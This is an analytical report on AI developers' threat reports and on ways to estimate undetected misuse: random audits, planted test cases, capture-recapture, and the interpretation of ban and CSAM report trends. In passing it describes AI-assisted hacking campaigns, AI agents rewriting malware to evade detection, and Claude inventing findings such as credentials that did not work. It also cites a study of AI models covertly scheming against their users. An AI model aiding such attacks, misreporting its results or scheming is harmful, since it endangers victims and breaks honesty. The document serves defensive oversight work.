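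The research firm Forrester concedes that AI companies' threat reports are marketing but defends publishing them. Its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argues that security teams that dismiss the reports as hype miss valuable information, since only a model's provider can see how attackers use it. Forrester also objects to holding AI companies to the standard of the best security vendors.

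Forrester gives a good reason to read the GTG-1002 report, but its argument can't replace the missing evidence. Private sharing helps Anthropic's partners, but a hospital or small company without a sharing agreement still can't check whether the group attacked it. Anthropic did include facts that weaken its headline. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

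A risk officer can reasonably record GTG-1002 as one September 2025 operation with about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins. The 80–90% figure is too loosely defined to compare with figures from later cases.

Anthropic has since published more evidence, including indicators for several hacking groups in its September 2026 report. Microsoft's own report, published in July, partly supports one of the cases. It covers the method that GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi systems.

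### Why companies publish and why they hold back

Companies usually give shared defence as their reason for publishing, and there is evidence that publishing helps. OpenAI could connect its 2024 case to Anthropic's because Anthropic had published in detail. Publication may also deter some actors, such as commercial firms with clients to lose. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic named LKM Company, a French advertising agency, as the operator of about 70 fake news websites. State agencies may not mind the attention. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, speculated to CyberScoop that the GTG-1002 hackers wanted to be seen, to show Washington what they could do. If she was right, the report on them served their purpose.

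Companies also have reputational and policy reasons to publish threat reports. According to Forrester, AI companies want customers to see that they detected the misuse, stopped it and added new protections. Publishing also shows lawmakers that a company can regulate itself. OpenAI's June 2026 report presents AI infrastructure as a foundation of US technological leadership, which is a political argument as well as background to the case.

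A company may also have good or bad reasons to withhold a case. Describing misuse can be embarrassing because it often means admitting that the safeguards failed. Publishing too early could warn suspects during a live investigation. Details can also teach other attackers. Easterly wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures from the GTG-1002 campaign, which could help defenders but also anyone hoping to copy it.

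These motives probably lead companies to favour cases that they handled well. A company can comfortably publish an operation that it stopped and that exploited a weakness it has since fixed. It has less reason to publish one that it noticed a year late or still can't prevent. Published cases may therefore make a developer's enforcement look better than it is, even if every sentence in them is true.

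### Do attackers gain speed or new abilities?

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining novel offensive capability from its models. This claim is reassuring, but it rested on cases in which ChatGPT had refused openly malicious requests, which may limit its use as a risk indicator. One Russian-speaking malware developer instead asked for pieces of code that looked harmless by themselves. OpenAI found no evidence that access to its models gave the developer anything unavailable from public sources.

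OpenAI's statement covered only its own models and the cases it had found. Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 about three weeks earlier but had not yet told the public. A month after OpenAI's statement, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using new AI-enabled malware in active operations. But in February 2026, the Google group was again describing productivity gains, this time in reconnaissance, malware development and the manipulation of victims. Someone who read only one of these reports could have formed quite a different view of how attackers were using AI from someone who read another.

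Whether the claim still holds depends on what "novel" means. If it means a new type of attack, the claim has held up fairly well. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, as attackers did before AI. But the attacks took less time and labor. Some breaches took only two or three hours, and individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel.

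The claim no longer holds if "novel" includes finding previously unknown weaknesses. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, ran a research programme that used Claude to look for flaws in security products around the clock. The group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and confirmed them in its own lab. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw for which no fix exists yet) that it believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented the attack.

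The claim is weakest if "novel" means new to the attacker. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14. The same person built a search engine for leaked personal data, with tens of millions of entries. Anthropic judges that campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Klein similarly estimated that GTG-1002 would have taken about ten people without AI. Neither estimate comes from a controlled comparison, but both would have to be far off to be wrong that AI reduced the number of people needed.

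Speed can also amount to a new ability. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. Hackers have long rewritten malware after detection, but it used to take them long enough that a new detection method protected defenders for a while. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can produce them.

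For propaganda, OpenAI's original description still fits better. In February 2026 OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations in October closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

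Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thought AI had helped the Iranians more than that. They had invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Linvill told NPR that a few years ago, an Iranian operation would have struggled to write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

Most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved no new techniques, so an alarm triggered only by new techniques would have missed them. The number of victims per operator and the time from first access to data theft would have been more informative, where a company publishes them.

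### When a developer publishes nothing

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the large developers that publish a continuing series of reports on how people misuse their models. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to publish a comparable series. Microsoft's threat intelligence team writes about hacking groups, including their use of AI, but its reports are not a regular record of how people misuse Microsoft's own models.

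Having no published cases doesn't make a developer safer. Suppose two developers each have 50 operations on their services. One employs investigators, finds 20 and publishes seven. The other employs no investigators and finds none. A ranking by published cases would favor the second developer, even though all 50 operations are still running on its service. A third developer might find 20 and publish none. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from copies that run on other people's computers.

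Misuse can also move from a developer that publishes threat reports to one that doesn't. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider programme ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. The case is now on OpenAI's record, even though its model refused to plan the campaign, and is missing from the record of any other developer whose model helped.

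A buyer or regulator comparing developers should treat a missing report as missing data, not as zero cases. They also should not penalise a developer merely for publishing more cases, since the easiest way to avoid the penalty would be to stop publishing. It is more useful to ask every developer, privately if necessary, how many operations it disrupted in a given period and how many people it has looking for them.

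### Questions to put to any threat report

1. What period do the cases cover? The publication date is a poor guide, and even the text may be inconsistent. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, the introduction refers to the past eight months and the cyber section to the past six, although both cover the same nine months.

2. How did the company find and choose the cases? Some depend on outside help. OpenAI began its July 2026 investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. More tips could produce more cases without any increase in misuse.

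3. What does one case stand for? Behind the French agency's roughly 70 websites and at least 8,913 articles, Anthropic found a single Claude account.

4. What evidence is public? A conversation log, a criminal's boast and an investigator's inference deserve different amounts of trust. It also helps to know whether outsiders can search for the indicators themselves.

5. Has anyone outside the company confirmed the case, and which part of it? In February 2026 OpenAI described scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. The FBI had issued a public warning about the scam. This supports the existence of the fraud but not OpenAI's account of how the scammers used ChatGPT.

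6. Which model did the actor use, and what did it contribute? In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign built around a fake research institute. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the institute but not the articles on its website, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled came from elsewhere on the internet. If no case involves the newest model, delay may be part of the reason.

7. What happened in the end? A ban doesn't show whether the actor succeeded, and neither does a refusal. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

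## Estimating the misuse that goes undetected

A threat report can describe only operations that somebody found. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crime that never enters the official record, and they have studied it since the 19th century. A developer's ban total also has a dark figure, which is the misuse that no detector, reviewer or outside tip picked up. There are ways to estimate how many of these cases there are.

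### The dark figure in crime and medicine

Governments estimate unreported crime by asking people which crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. A US survey found 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households in 2024, of which victims had reported 29.8, or about 31%, to the police, as Remrey and Tinney (2026) report in *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*. Serious crimes don't always have higher reporting rates. Victims reported 73% of robberies but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*.

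An incomplete record can give the wrong trend if the share it misses changes, as it often does. Between 2021 and 2022, the survey's rate of violent crime, excluding simple assault, rose from 5.6 to 9.8 per 1,000 people, while the rate in police records rose from 3.8 to 4.0. The two sources cover slightly different people and offences, and the survey has sampling error, but neither seems large enough to explain the difference. The rate of these crimes that victims said they had reported to the police also rose, from 2.9 to 4.7 per 1,000, so some crimes may have been left out of police records even though the victim contacted the police.

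British figures on computer misuse, which here means hacking and viruses, are closer to the subject. The Office for National Statistics compares its crime survey with offences reported to a national fraud and cybercrime service:

| Year ending | Incidents in the survey | Offences reported | Reported offences as a share of survey incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | About 1.02 million | 40,832 | 4% |
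| March 2025 | 692,000 | 55,576 | 8% |
| June 2026 | 817,000 | 62,241 | 8% |

In the year to March 2025, the survey estimate fell by 32% while reported offences rose by 36%, so someone watching only the reports would have got the direction wrong. Applying a fixed correction factor to the reports is also risky. In 2024 there were about 25 survey incidents for every reported offence, but multiplying the 2025 reports by 25 would have given 1.4 million incidents, twice the survey's estimate. These comparisons are rough because the survey leaves out businesses and a new reporting system replaced the old one in December 2025.

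Medicine has the same problem with drug side effects, which doctors mostly report voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the side effects found by intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. Even in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

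Reporting rates also vary widely between places. In Canada, doctors reported 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Both figures come from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Because rates vary this much between similar illnesses, an AI developer can't apply a reporting rate from another field to its own bans.

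### What carries over to AI

Victim surveys work for crimes such as burglary because people usually know when they have been burgled. A job seeker who loses money to a fake recruiter may realise that it was fraud, but can't tell whether Claude, another model or a person wrote the messages. A survey can therefore estimate how much fraud there is, but not how much of it involved AI or a particular company's model.

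A developer keeps records of most conversations on its service, so it can check a sample for misuse that nobody noticed. The police can't do the same for crime because they have no recording of every street. But the developer's records don't cover what happens outside its service, and some kinds of misuse are hard to recognise even in the logs.

### The misuse a developer is least likely to see

The 2026 essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes providers' logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI, but predicts that this evidence will get worse. The logs don't cover open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines, and the essay argues that attackers will move to such models if the models become about as cost-effective as commercial ones. Attackers could also move because commercial safeguards get in their way, or because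 their attacks don't need the best models.

In early 2026, the move to self-hosted models had begun but hadn't gone far. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* found growing interest in these models on criminal forums, along with many complaints about their quality. One seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". Self-hosting may become more practical, because open-weight models keep improving. If a developer's bans fall after it tightens its safeguards, some of the misuse may have moved to places where the developer has no logs.

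When attackers split their work among several AI providers, each provider sees only part of the evidence. For example, attackers breached Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Live Science (2026), they used Claude for most of the hands-on hacking and ChatGPT to make sense of the stolen data. Sorting through documents looks much less alarming than breaking into a tax authority, especially when the provider can't see the break-in.

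Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, uncovered this case when it searched online for traces of recent attacks and found long, publicly readable conversations with Claude. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts and said its models had refused the attempts it identified, while Gambit said ChatGPT had given the attackers useful help. Both statements may be true if OpenAI identified only the openly malicious requests.

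Gambit reported breaches at nine agencies, but Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied one. Gambit also had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. The point about detection still holds, because both AI companies confirmed that they had banned accounts.

When access is stolen or resold, the developer has logs of the misuse, but they are under the wrong name. If a criminal uses a business's stolen login, the traffic appears to come from a paying customer with a long, harmless history. Resold access also obscures who is responsible, because one account can carry requests from many buyers, as in the distillation campaigns. Even if the developer detects the misuse, it may ban the wrong person.

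Harm that looks like ordinary work is probably the hardest to recognise. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a malware framework so well made that the researchers first took it for the work of a well-funded team. The planning documents looked like those of any large software project, with schedules, coding standards and three teams. The developer's security mistakes later exposed the internal files, which showed that one person had probably built the framework with an AI programming assistant and had a working version in less than a week.

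Without those mistakes, VoidLink would have been recorded as a team's work, with no mention of AI. Check Point Research asked how many similar frameworks had left no such evidence. In a later digest, it added that capable actors leave far fewer traces on open forums than beginners do. The actors in known cases are therefore probably less skilled, on average, than those in unknown ones.

### Random audits

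The most direct way to estimate what the detectors miss is to draw conversations at random, flagged or not, and have reviewers judge them. If reviewers find violations in 12 of 100,000 conversations, the estimated share is 0.012%. The 95% interval, which accounts for variation between random samples, runs from about 0.006% to 0.021%.

The developer can use this estimate to calculate a detection rate. If the service handled a billion conversations that month, about 120,000 of them broke the rules, with a plausible range of 62,000 to 210,000. If the developer correctly identified 30,000 violating conversations in the same month, it caught about 25% of the total. The plausible range for that rate is wide, from 14% to 48%, but it rules out a claim that the detectors catch 90% of violations.

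Random audits don't work well for rare harms. If one conversation in 10 million involves a serious attempt to make a weapon, a sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. A developer would have to review 120 million conversations to expect to find 12. At a minute per conversation, one full-time reviewer would need almost a year for the smaller sample and more than a thousand years for the larger one.

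The developer could use a model as the reviewer, but even a low error rate matters when violations are this rare. A reviewer that wrongly marks 0.01% of harmless conversations as violations would add about 10 false violations to the 12 real ones. People could check those 22 cases in an afternoon, but to find violations that the reviewer marked as harmless, they would have to read almost 100,000 conversations.

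Sampling more heavily from conversations that the detector rates as slightly suspicious can help, as long as the analyst corrects for the uneven sampling. But this adds little if the detector scores the misuse the same as ordinary traffic.

Even a careful human reviewer will miss some violations. The fake recruiter's request for better English looks harmless to anyone who sees only that conversation. An audit of single conversations could also have sampled many prompts from the distillation campaigns and found nothing wrong, because only the pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. Reviewers would catch more of this misuse by sampling whole accounts, including their history and links to other accounts, but this takes longer and means reading much more of innocent people's private conversations.

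Audits also can't cover conversations that the developer has agreed not to keep. It is best to report the result as the share of reviewable conversations with a recognisable violation, which is probably lower than the true share of misuse.

### Planted test cases

A developer can also test its detection system by staging misuse. Staff or contractors send harmful requests from test accounts, without telling the reviewers, and count how many the system catches. The share caught is an estimate of the detection rate.

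Suppose the testers plant 200 cases and the developer catches 150, or 75% (95% interval: about 68% to 81%). If the developer confirmed 600 real cases in the same period, the estimated total is 600 / 0.75 = 800, so the developer missed about 200. This method works for harms too rare for a random audit, because the testers can plant as many cases as they need.

Each planted case should go through every stage that a real one would. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 90% of misusing accounts but only 72% ended up banned, so a test that stopped at the flag would underestimate how many escape a ban. The developer also has to remove the test accounts from its statistics, or they will be counted as real misuse.

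The main problem is that planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Testers tend to imitate misuse they have heard of, which is usually misuse that somebody has already caught. Real threat actors can try again with a new approach, spread their work over weeks and build a believable account history. In the example, if the developer catches 75% of planted cases but only 40% of real ones, the 600 confirmed cases imply a total of 1,500, so it has missed 900 cases rather than the estimated 200. The 95% interval does not include this error because it covers only chance variation in the test.

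Testers can make the cases more realistic by basing some of them on misuse that outsiders found first, such as the Mexican breach. It also helps if the people writing the cases don't know how the detectors work. Testers should report results separately for each type of misuse, since a detector that catches 95% of requests about dangerous viruses may catch very little fraud. An overall rate would depend mostly on how many cases of each type the testers planted.

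### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. A developer can estimate the number of misuse operations in the same way, using two detection channels, such as automated classifiers and outside tips, as the two catches.

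Suppose the classifiers find 200 operations in a year and outside tips lead to 60, and 30 of the operations appear in both lists. The classifiers found half of the operations that came in through tips, so if those are a fair sample, the classifiers find about half of all operations:

estimated total = (found by channel A × found by channel B) / found by both = 200 × 60 / 30 = 400

Together the two channels found 200 + 60 − 30 = 230 different operations, so they missed about 170 of an estimated 400. Accounting for chance alone, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 300 to 500.

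The calculation assumes that an operation found through one channel is no more or less likely to be found through the other. In practice, both channels often find the same obvious cases. A careless fraudster who sends thousands of crude messages will trigger the classifiers and annoy enough people that someone sends a tip. If this raised the overlap from 30 to 45, the estimate would fall to 267, and the developer would think it had missed only 52 operations. The overlap also grows if investigators use tips to search for accounts and then record the accounts they find as classifier hits.

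Some operations may be invisible to both channels. If another 750 careful operations never trigger a classifier or produce a tip, the two lists stay the same and the formula still gives 400, although the true total is 1,150. Capture–recapture can estimate only the operations that at least one channel had some chance of finding.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If staff fail to match 10 of the 30 operations that appear on both lists, the recorded overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 600. This mistake is easy to make when one list contains account numbers and the other contains names of websites or victims. Two channels that cover different products will also have little overlap, however many operations there are in total. If there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

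It helps to look for channels that work in very different ways. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* contrasts GTG-1002, which only Anthropic's own monitoring revealed, with the Mexican breach, which left records that outsiders could recover. Investigations of break-ins can therefore find cases that a developer's classifiers miss. But these investigations miss cases too. The essay on visibility cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

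Public posts are another possible channel, but they are better suited to finding deception by models than misuse by users. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users don't want. Users have good reason to post about a model that deceived them, but a fraudster has no reason to post a conversation in which the model helped.

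### What companies publish

The statistics that AI developers regularly publish, such as bans and reports to NCMEC, mostly count misuse that the companies found. They don't give the share of all conversations that involve misuse, so readers can't work out how much the companies missed.

OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6 are more useful here because they resemble the results of a planted test. But they come from a prepared and deliberately hard set of cases, so dividing OpenAI's bans by them would not give total misuse.

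Social media companies have for years used random samples to publish estimates of how often users view content that breaks the rules. Each quarter, YouTube samples video views and reviewers check the videos, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. YouTube uses this to estimate the "violative view rate", the share of views that went to videos breaking the rules, excluding spam. In late 2017 the rate was between 0.63% and 0.72%, the NZ Herald reported in 2021. On Facebook, violent and graphic content made up about 0.09% of views in the first quarter of 2025, and bullying and harassment made up 0.07–0.08%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

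Facebook's owner, Meta, also publishes its precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Precision is more informative alongside prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, because precision can improve while prevalence gets worse. In early 2025 Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes, while violent content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

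These rates depend on the rules and on the reviewers. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after it tightened its gambling policy, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, so its next figures could change even if users' behavior doesn't. Running the old and new methods on the same sample would show how much of any change comes from the method. Outsiders can also check the method, as an expert at the consulting firm Analysis Group did when Google asked for a review of how YouTube draws its sample.

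A low rate of misuse can still mean a large amount of harm. YouTube told reporters in 2021 that it would not disclose the total number of views of rule-breaking videos. On a platform with a billion views a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million views of such videos each day. An AI developer that publishes a misuse rate should therefore also publish the number of conversations the rate applies to.

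AI developers would need to adapt the measure. Counting views makes sense for a public video, because a rule-breaking video that nobody watches does little harm. A chatbot conversation usually has one reader, who may be the threat actor. It would be better to count conversations or accounts, and to estimate each type of misuse separately so that spam doesn't hide the other types.

A single disclosure can greatly change what outsiders know. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tried to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. This is harm to users rather than misuse, but the counting problem is the same. Using a public database, the paper counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 range came from only 12 database entries, nine of which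 were individual cases or safety tests. Almost all of the increase must therefore have come from the other three, which described many people at once. One of those three was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users were affected.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or when experts can't agree on one. A developer might have a good estimate of spam on its service, a rough one of fraud, and none of what people do with its open-weight models. It should then write "unknown" for the open-weight models instead of leaving a blank.

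## Deciding whether a rising count means more misuse or better detection

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. More misuse, more users, a better detector or a stricter rule could each cause an increase like this. A developer could tell these causes apart fairly easily if it had a reliable estimate of its detection rate in each period. AI developers don't publish such estimates, so outsiders have to compare the ban total with whatever other numbers a company releases.

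### Anthropic's jump in bans

Anthropic's Transparency Hub covers four half-year periods. The last two columns follow from the other three:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
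| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

The published grounds for a ban widened over this time. When Anthropic released its first figures in February 2025, it mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, and it used the same wording that August. By January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and of its supported regions policy, which covers where people may use Claude. But the new wording first appeared with the figures for late 2025, when bans only doubled. The eightfold jump came half a year later, with no further change in the wording. Anthropic may also have banned people for these reasons before it listed them.

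A company can enforce a rule more strictly without rewording it, and there are signs that Anthropic did. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (July 2026) reports that the company stepped up its efforts to detect users in unsupported regions, for example by checking computers' time zones and targeting services that relay requests through overseas accounts. The article came out just after the period ended, so some of these measures may have come too late to affect the total. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), which contains a copy of Anthropic's help page, shows that by April 2026 the company was also introducing identity checks for a few uses of Claude. Both measures could raise the number of bans without any change in harmful use, because the total counts a person banned for using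 Claude for homework in an unsupported country the same as a banned fraudster.

Anthropic published the 11.4 million figure without explaining the jump or dividing the bans by reason.

User growth must account for part of the rise in bans, but the available figures on growth are poor. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by a factor of 14, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Bans rose by a factor of 16.5 over the same period, so bans per dollar of revenue grew by only about 18%.

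However, revenue is a bad stand-in for the number of accounts. According to the investor-research site Sacra, about 11,900 large customers brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. Net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Much of the 14-fold growth therefore probably came from the same companies using Claude more. If the number of accounts only tripled, bans per account rose more than fivefold.

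Dividing the 11.4 million bans by the 40 million smaller customers would be no better. The result, 28%, is not a misuse rate, because the two numbers cover different groups. The customers are people and businesses that paid, while the bans probably include many free accounts and many that someone opened in bulk and lost within days.

Anthropic has published one figure whose numerator and denominator match. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, it estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate still depends on detection, and Anthropic warned that it could change as monitoring improves. The company also expanded its detection systems in August and September 2026, so a further rise in its ban total for the second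 half of the year would not by itself be evidence of more misuse.

The most likely explanation for the jump is a mix of user growth, stricter enforcement of the location rules and bans on fraudulent accounts opened in bulk, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each contributed. The company has published nothing to suggest that harmful use rose eightfold in six months.

### What the successful appeals show

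Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Bans that nobody appealed were probably wrong less often than those that somebody did, since a spammer who runs a thousand accounts, for example, has little reason to appeal. Anthropic's precision across all bans was therefore probably higher than 89.4%, the share of appeals that did not succeed.

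The opposite assumption is that every wrongly banned user appealed and won. In that case, only 42,000 of 11.4 million bans were wrong, and precision was 99.6%. This estimate is too high because some wrongly banned users give up or open another account, and reviewers may reject valid appeals.

A better estimate needs the share of wrongly banned users who end up winning an appeal:

wrongful bans = overturned bans / share of wrongly banned users who win an appeal

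If one in seven wrongful bans is overturned on appeal, the 42,000 successful appeals imply about 294,000 wrongful bans, or 2.6% of all bans. If only one in 20 is overturned, they imply 840,000, or 7.4%. Anthropic hasn't published the share of wrongful bans that are overturned, so the precision of its bans remains uncertain.

The trend in wrongful bans is easier to judge than their level. Overturned bans rose from 1.2 to 3.7 per 1,000. If the share of wrongly banned users who win an appeal stayed the same, the rate of wrongful bans also roughly tripled. But that share may have risen. A person banned over their location may be able to disprove the charge with a document, which is harder for someone accused of fraud. Reviewers may also have become more lenient.

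Wrongful bans probably don't explain much of the jump. If all of the roughly 10 million additional bans were mistakes, fewer than one in 200 wrongly banned users would have won an appeal. That is possible for free accounts, which cost nothing to replace, but it would be surprising. The appeals support the claim that Anthropic's enforcement became less accurate better than they support the claim that the rise was a false alarm.

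### Child safety reports by channel

OpenAI's reports to the CyberTipline rose even faster than Anthropic's bans, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. OpenAI attributed the increase to added review capacity and user growth. Readers can check roughly how much of it user growth explains.

According to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Interpolating linearly between these points gives about 2.5 times as many users in the first half of 2025 as in the first half of 2024. After adjusting for this growth, reports per user still rose roughly 30-fold. It is hard to believe that the average user became 30 times as likely to upload abuse material within a year, so most of the increase must have come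 from detection, review or new features.

Over the next year, OpenAI's reports rose by a factor of 1.7, to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT already had nearly twice as many users in December 2025 as on average in the first half of that year. Unless many of them then left, reports per user stayed about the same or fell slightly. User growth alone could therefore explain this second increase, unlike the first.

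How OpenAI groups content into reports doesn't seem to have affected this comparison. The 75,027 reports in 2025 covered 74,559 pieces of content, and the 126,597 in 2026 covered 126,226, or about one piece per report in both years.

Anthropic's child safety figures are harder to compare over time because the unit changed. The company gave the number of pieces of content for its first three periods (421, 613 and 5,005) and the number of reports for the first half of 2026 (15,079). One report can contain several images, so the two units aren't interchangeable. OpenAI's figures suggest that the difference may be small, but Anthropic may group content into reports differently.

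These figures also show why a ban total shouldn't be used as a measure of all misuse. Between late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic's bans fell by 37% while the content it reported rose by 46%.

A breakdown by detection channel can rule out some explanations for an increase. Anthropic's reported content jumped from 613 to 5,005 pieces in late 2025, just after the company added "detection classifiers" to its description of how it finds abuse material. It had previously mentioned only hash matching, which recognises known images. An outsider could reasonably have guessed that the classifiers were finding large amounts of new material.

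The figures for early 2026 make this less likely. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports, or 84% of the total, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. Another 193 reports concerned other offences such as grooming or trafficking, and Anthropic doesn't account for the remaining 254. Without the classifier, Anthropic would still have filed about 13,000 reports. The number of reports from hash matching alone was about 20 times the number of pieces it had found a year earlier.

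That doesn't prove that users uploaded 20 times as much known material. Hash matching improves over time because the list of known images grows. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. An image uploaded in early 2025 without a match might have matched a year later. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could count how many of its 2026 matches were already on the list at the start of 2025. It would also have to check whether it was scanning the same products in both periods.

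### The effect of a new reporting duty

The REPORT Act, which made US companies report child sex trafficking and online enticement, offers a clearer case because the date of the change is public. Platforms' trafficking reports to the CyberTipline rose more than twelvefold, from 8,480 in 2023, the year before the law, to 105,877 in 2025, its first full year, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and considers the new total a more realistic picture of how many children are trafficked online, which implies that the earlier reports missed most cases.

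The explanation is convincing, but the totals can't rule out that some of the rise was real growth in trafficking. One way to check is to look at reports from people whose duties the law didn't change, such as victims, who had no duty to report before or after the act. NCMEC received more than 5,700 reports directly from victims of all kinds of child exploitation in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. Exploitation may have increased, or more victims may have known where to report it. Even a doubling would explain only a small part of a twelvefold rise.

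When a company changes a rule, it can avoid much of this confusion by recording, for a few periods afterward, whether each case would also have counted under the old rule. This continues the old series alongside the new one, and the difference between them is the effect of the change. If platforms had done this in 2024, NCMEC could have shown how many of the 105,877 reports would have come in without the law.

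### Separating exposure from harm

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more general method, which separates changes in reporting, in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure.

It starts with a precisely worded question about who is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which events count, and over what period. A developer might ask, "Among accounts active on our service, how many attempted fraud per quarter?" The analyst then estimates both the number of harmful events and the exposure in two periods. Dividing the first by the second gives harm per unit of exposure. The two trends together place the risk in one of four classes:

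| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish the direction of either trend, the risk is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues also simulate how errors in the estimates could change the class and count any trend smaller than about 5% as unclassifiable.

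Their main example covers conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used user numbers and an OpenAI statistic to estimate that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's tests suggested that its models answered badly about 60% of the time until July 2025 and about 8% of the time by that October. The estimated number of conversations with a bad answer therefore rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of all such conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. The method gave a 59% probability that the risk was mitigating, 32% that it was unclassifiable and 10% that it was escalating.

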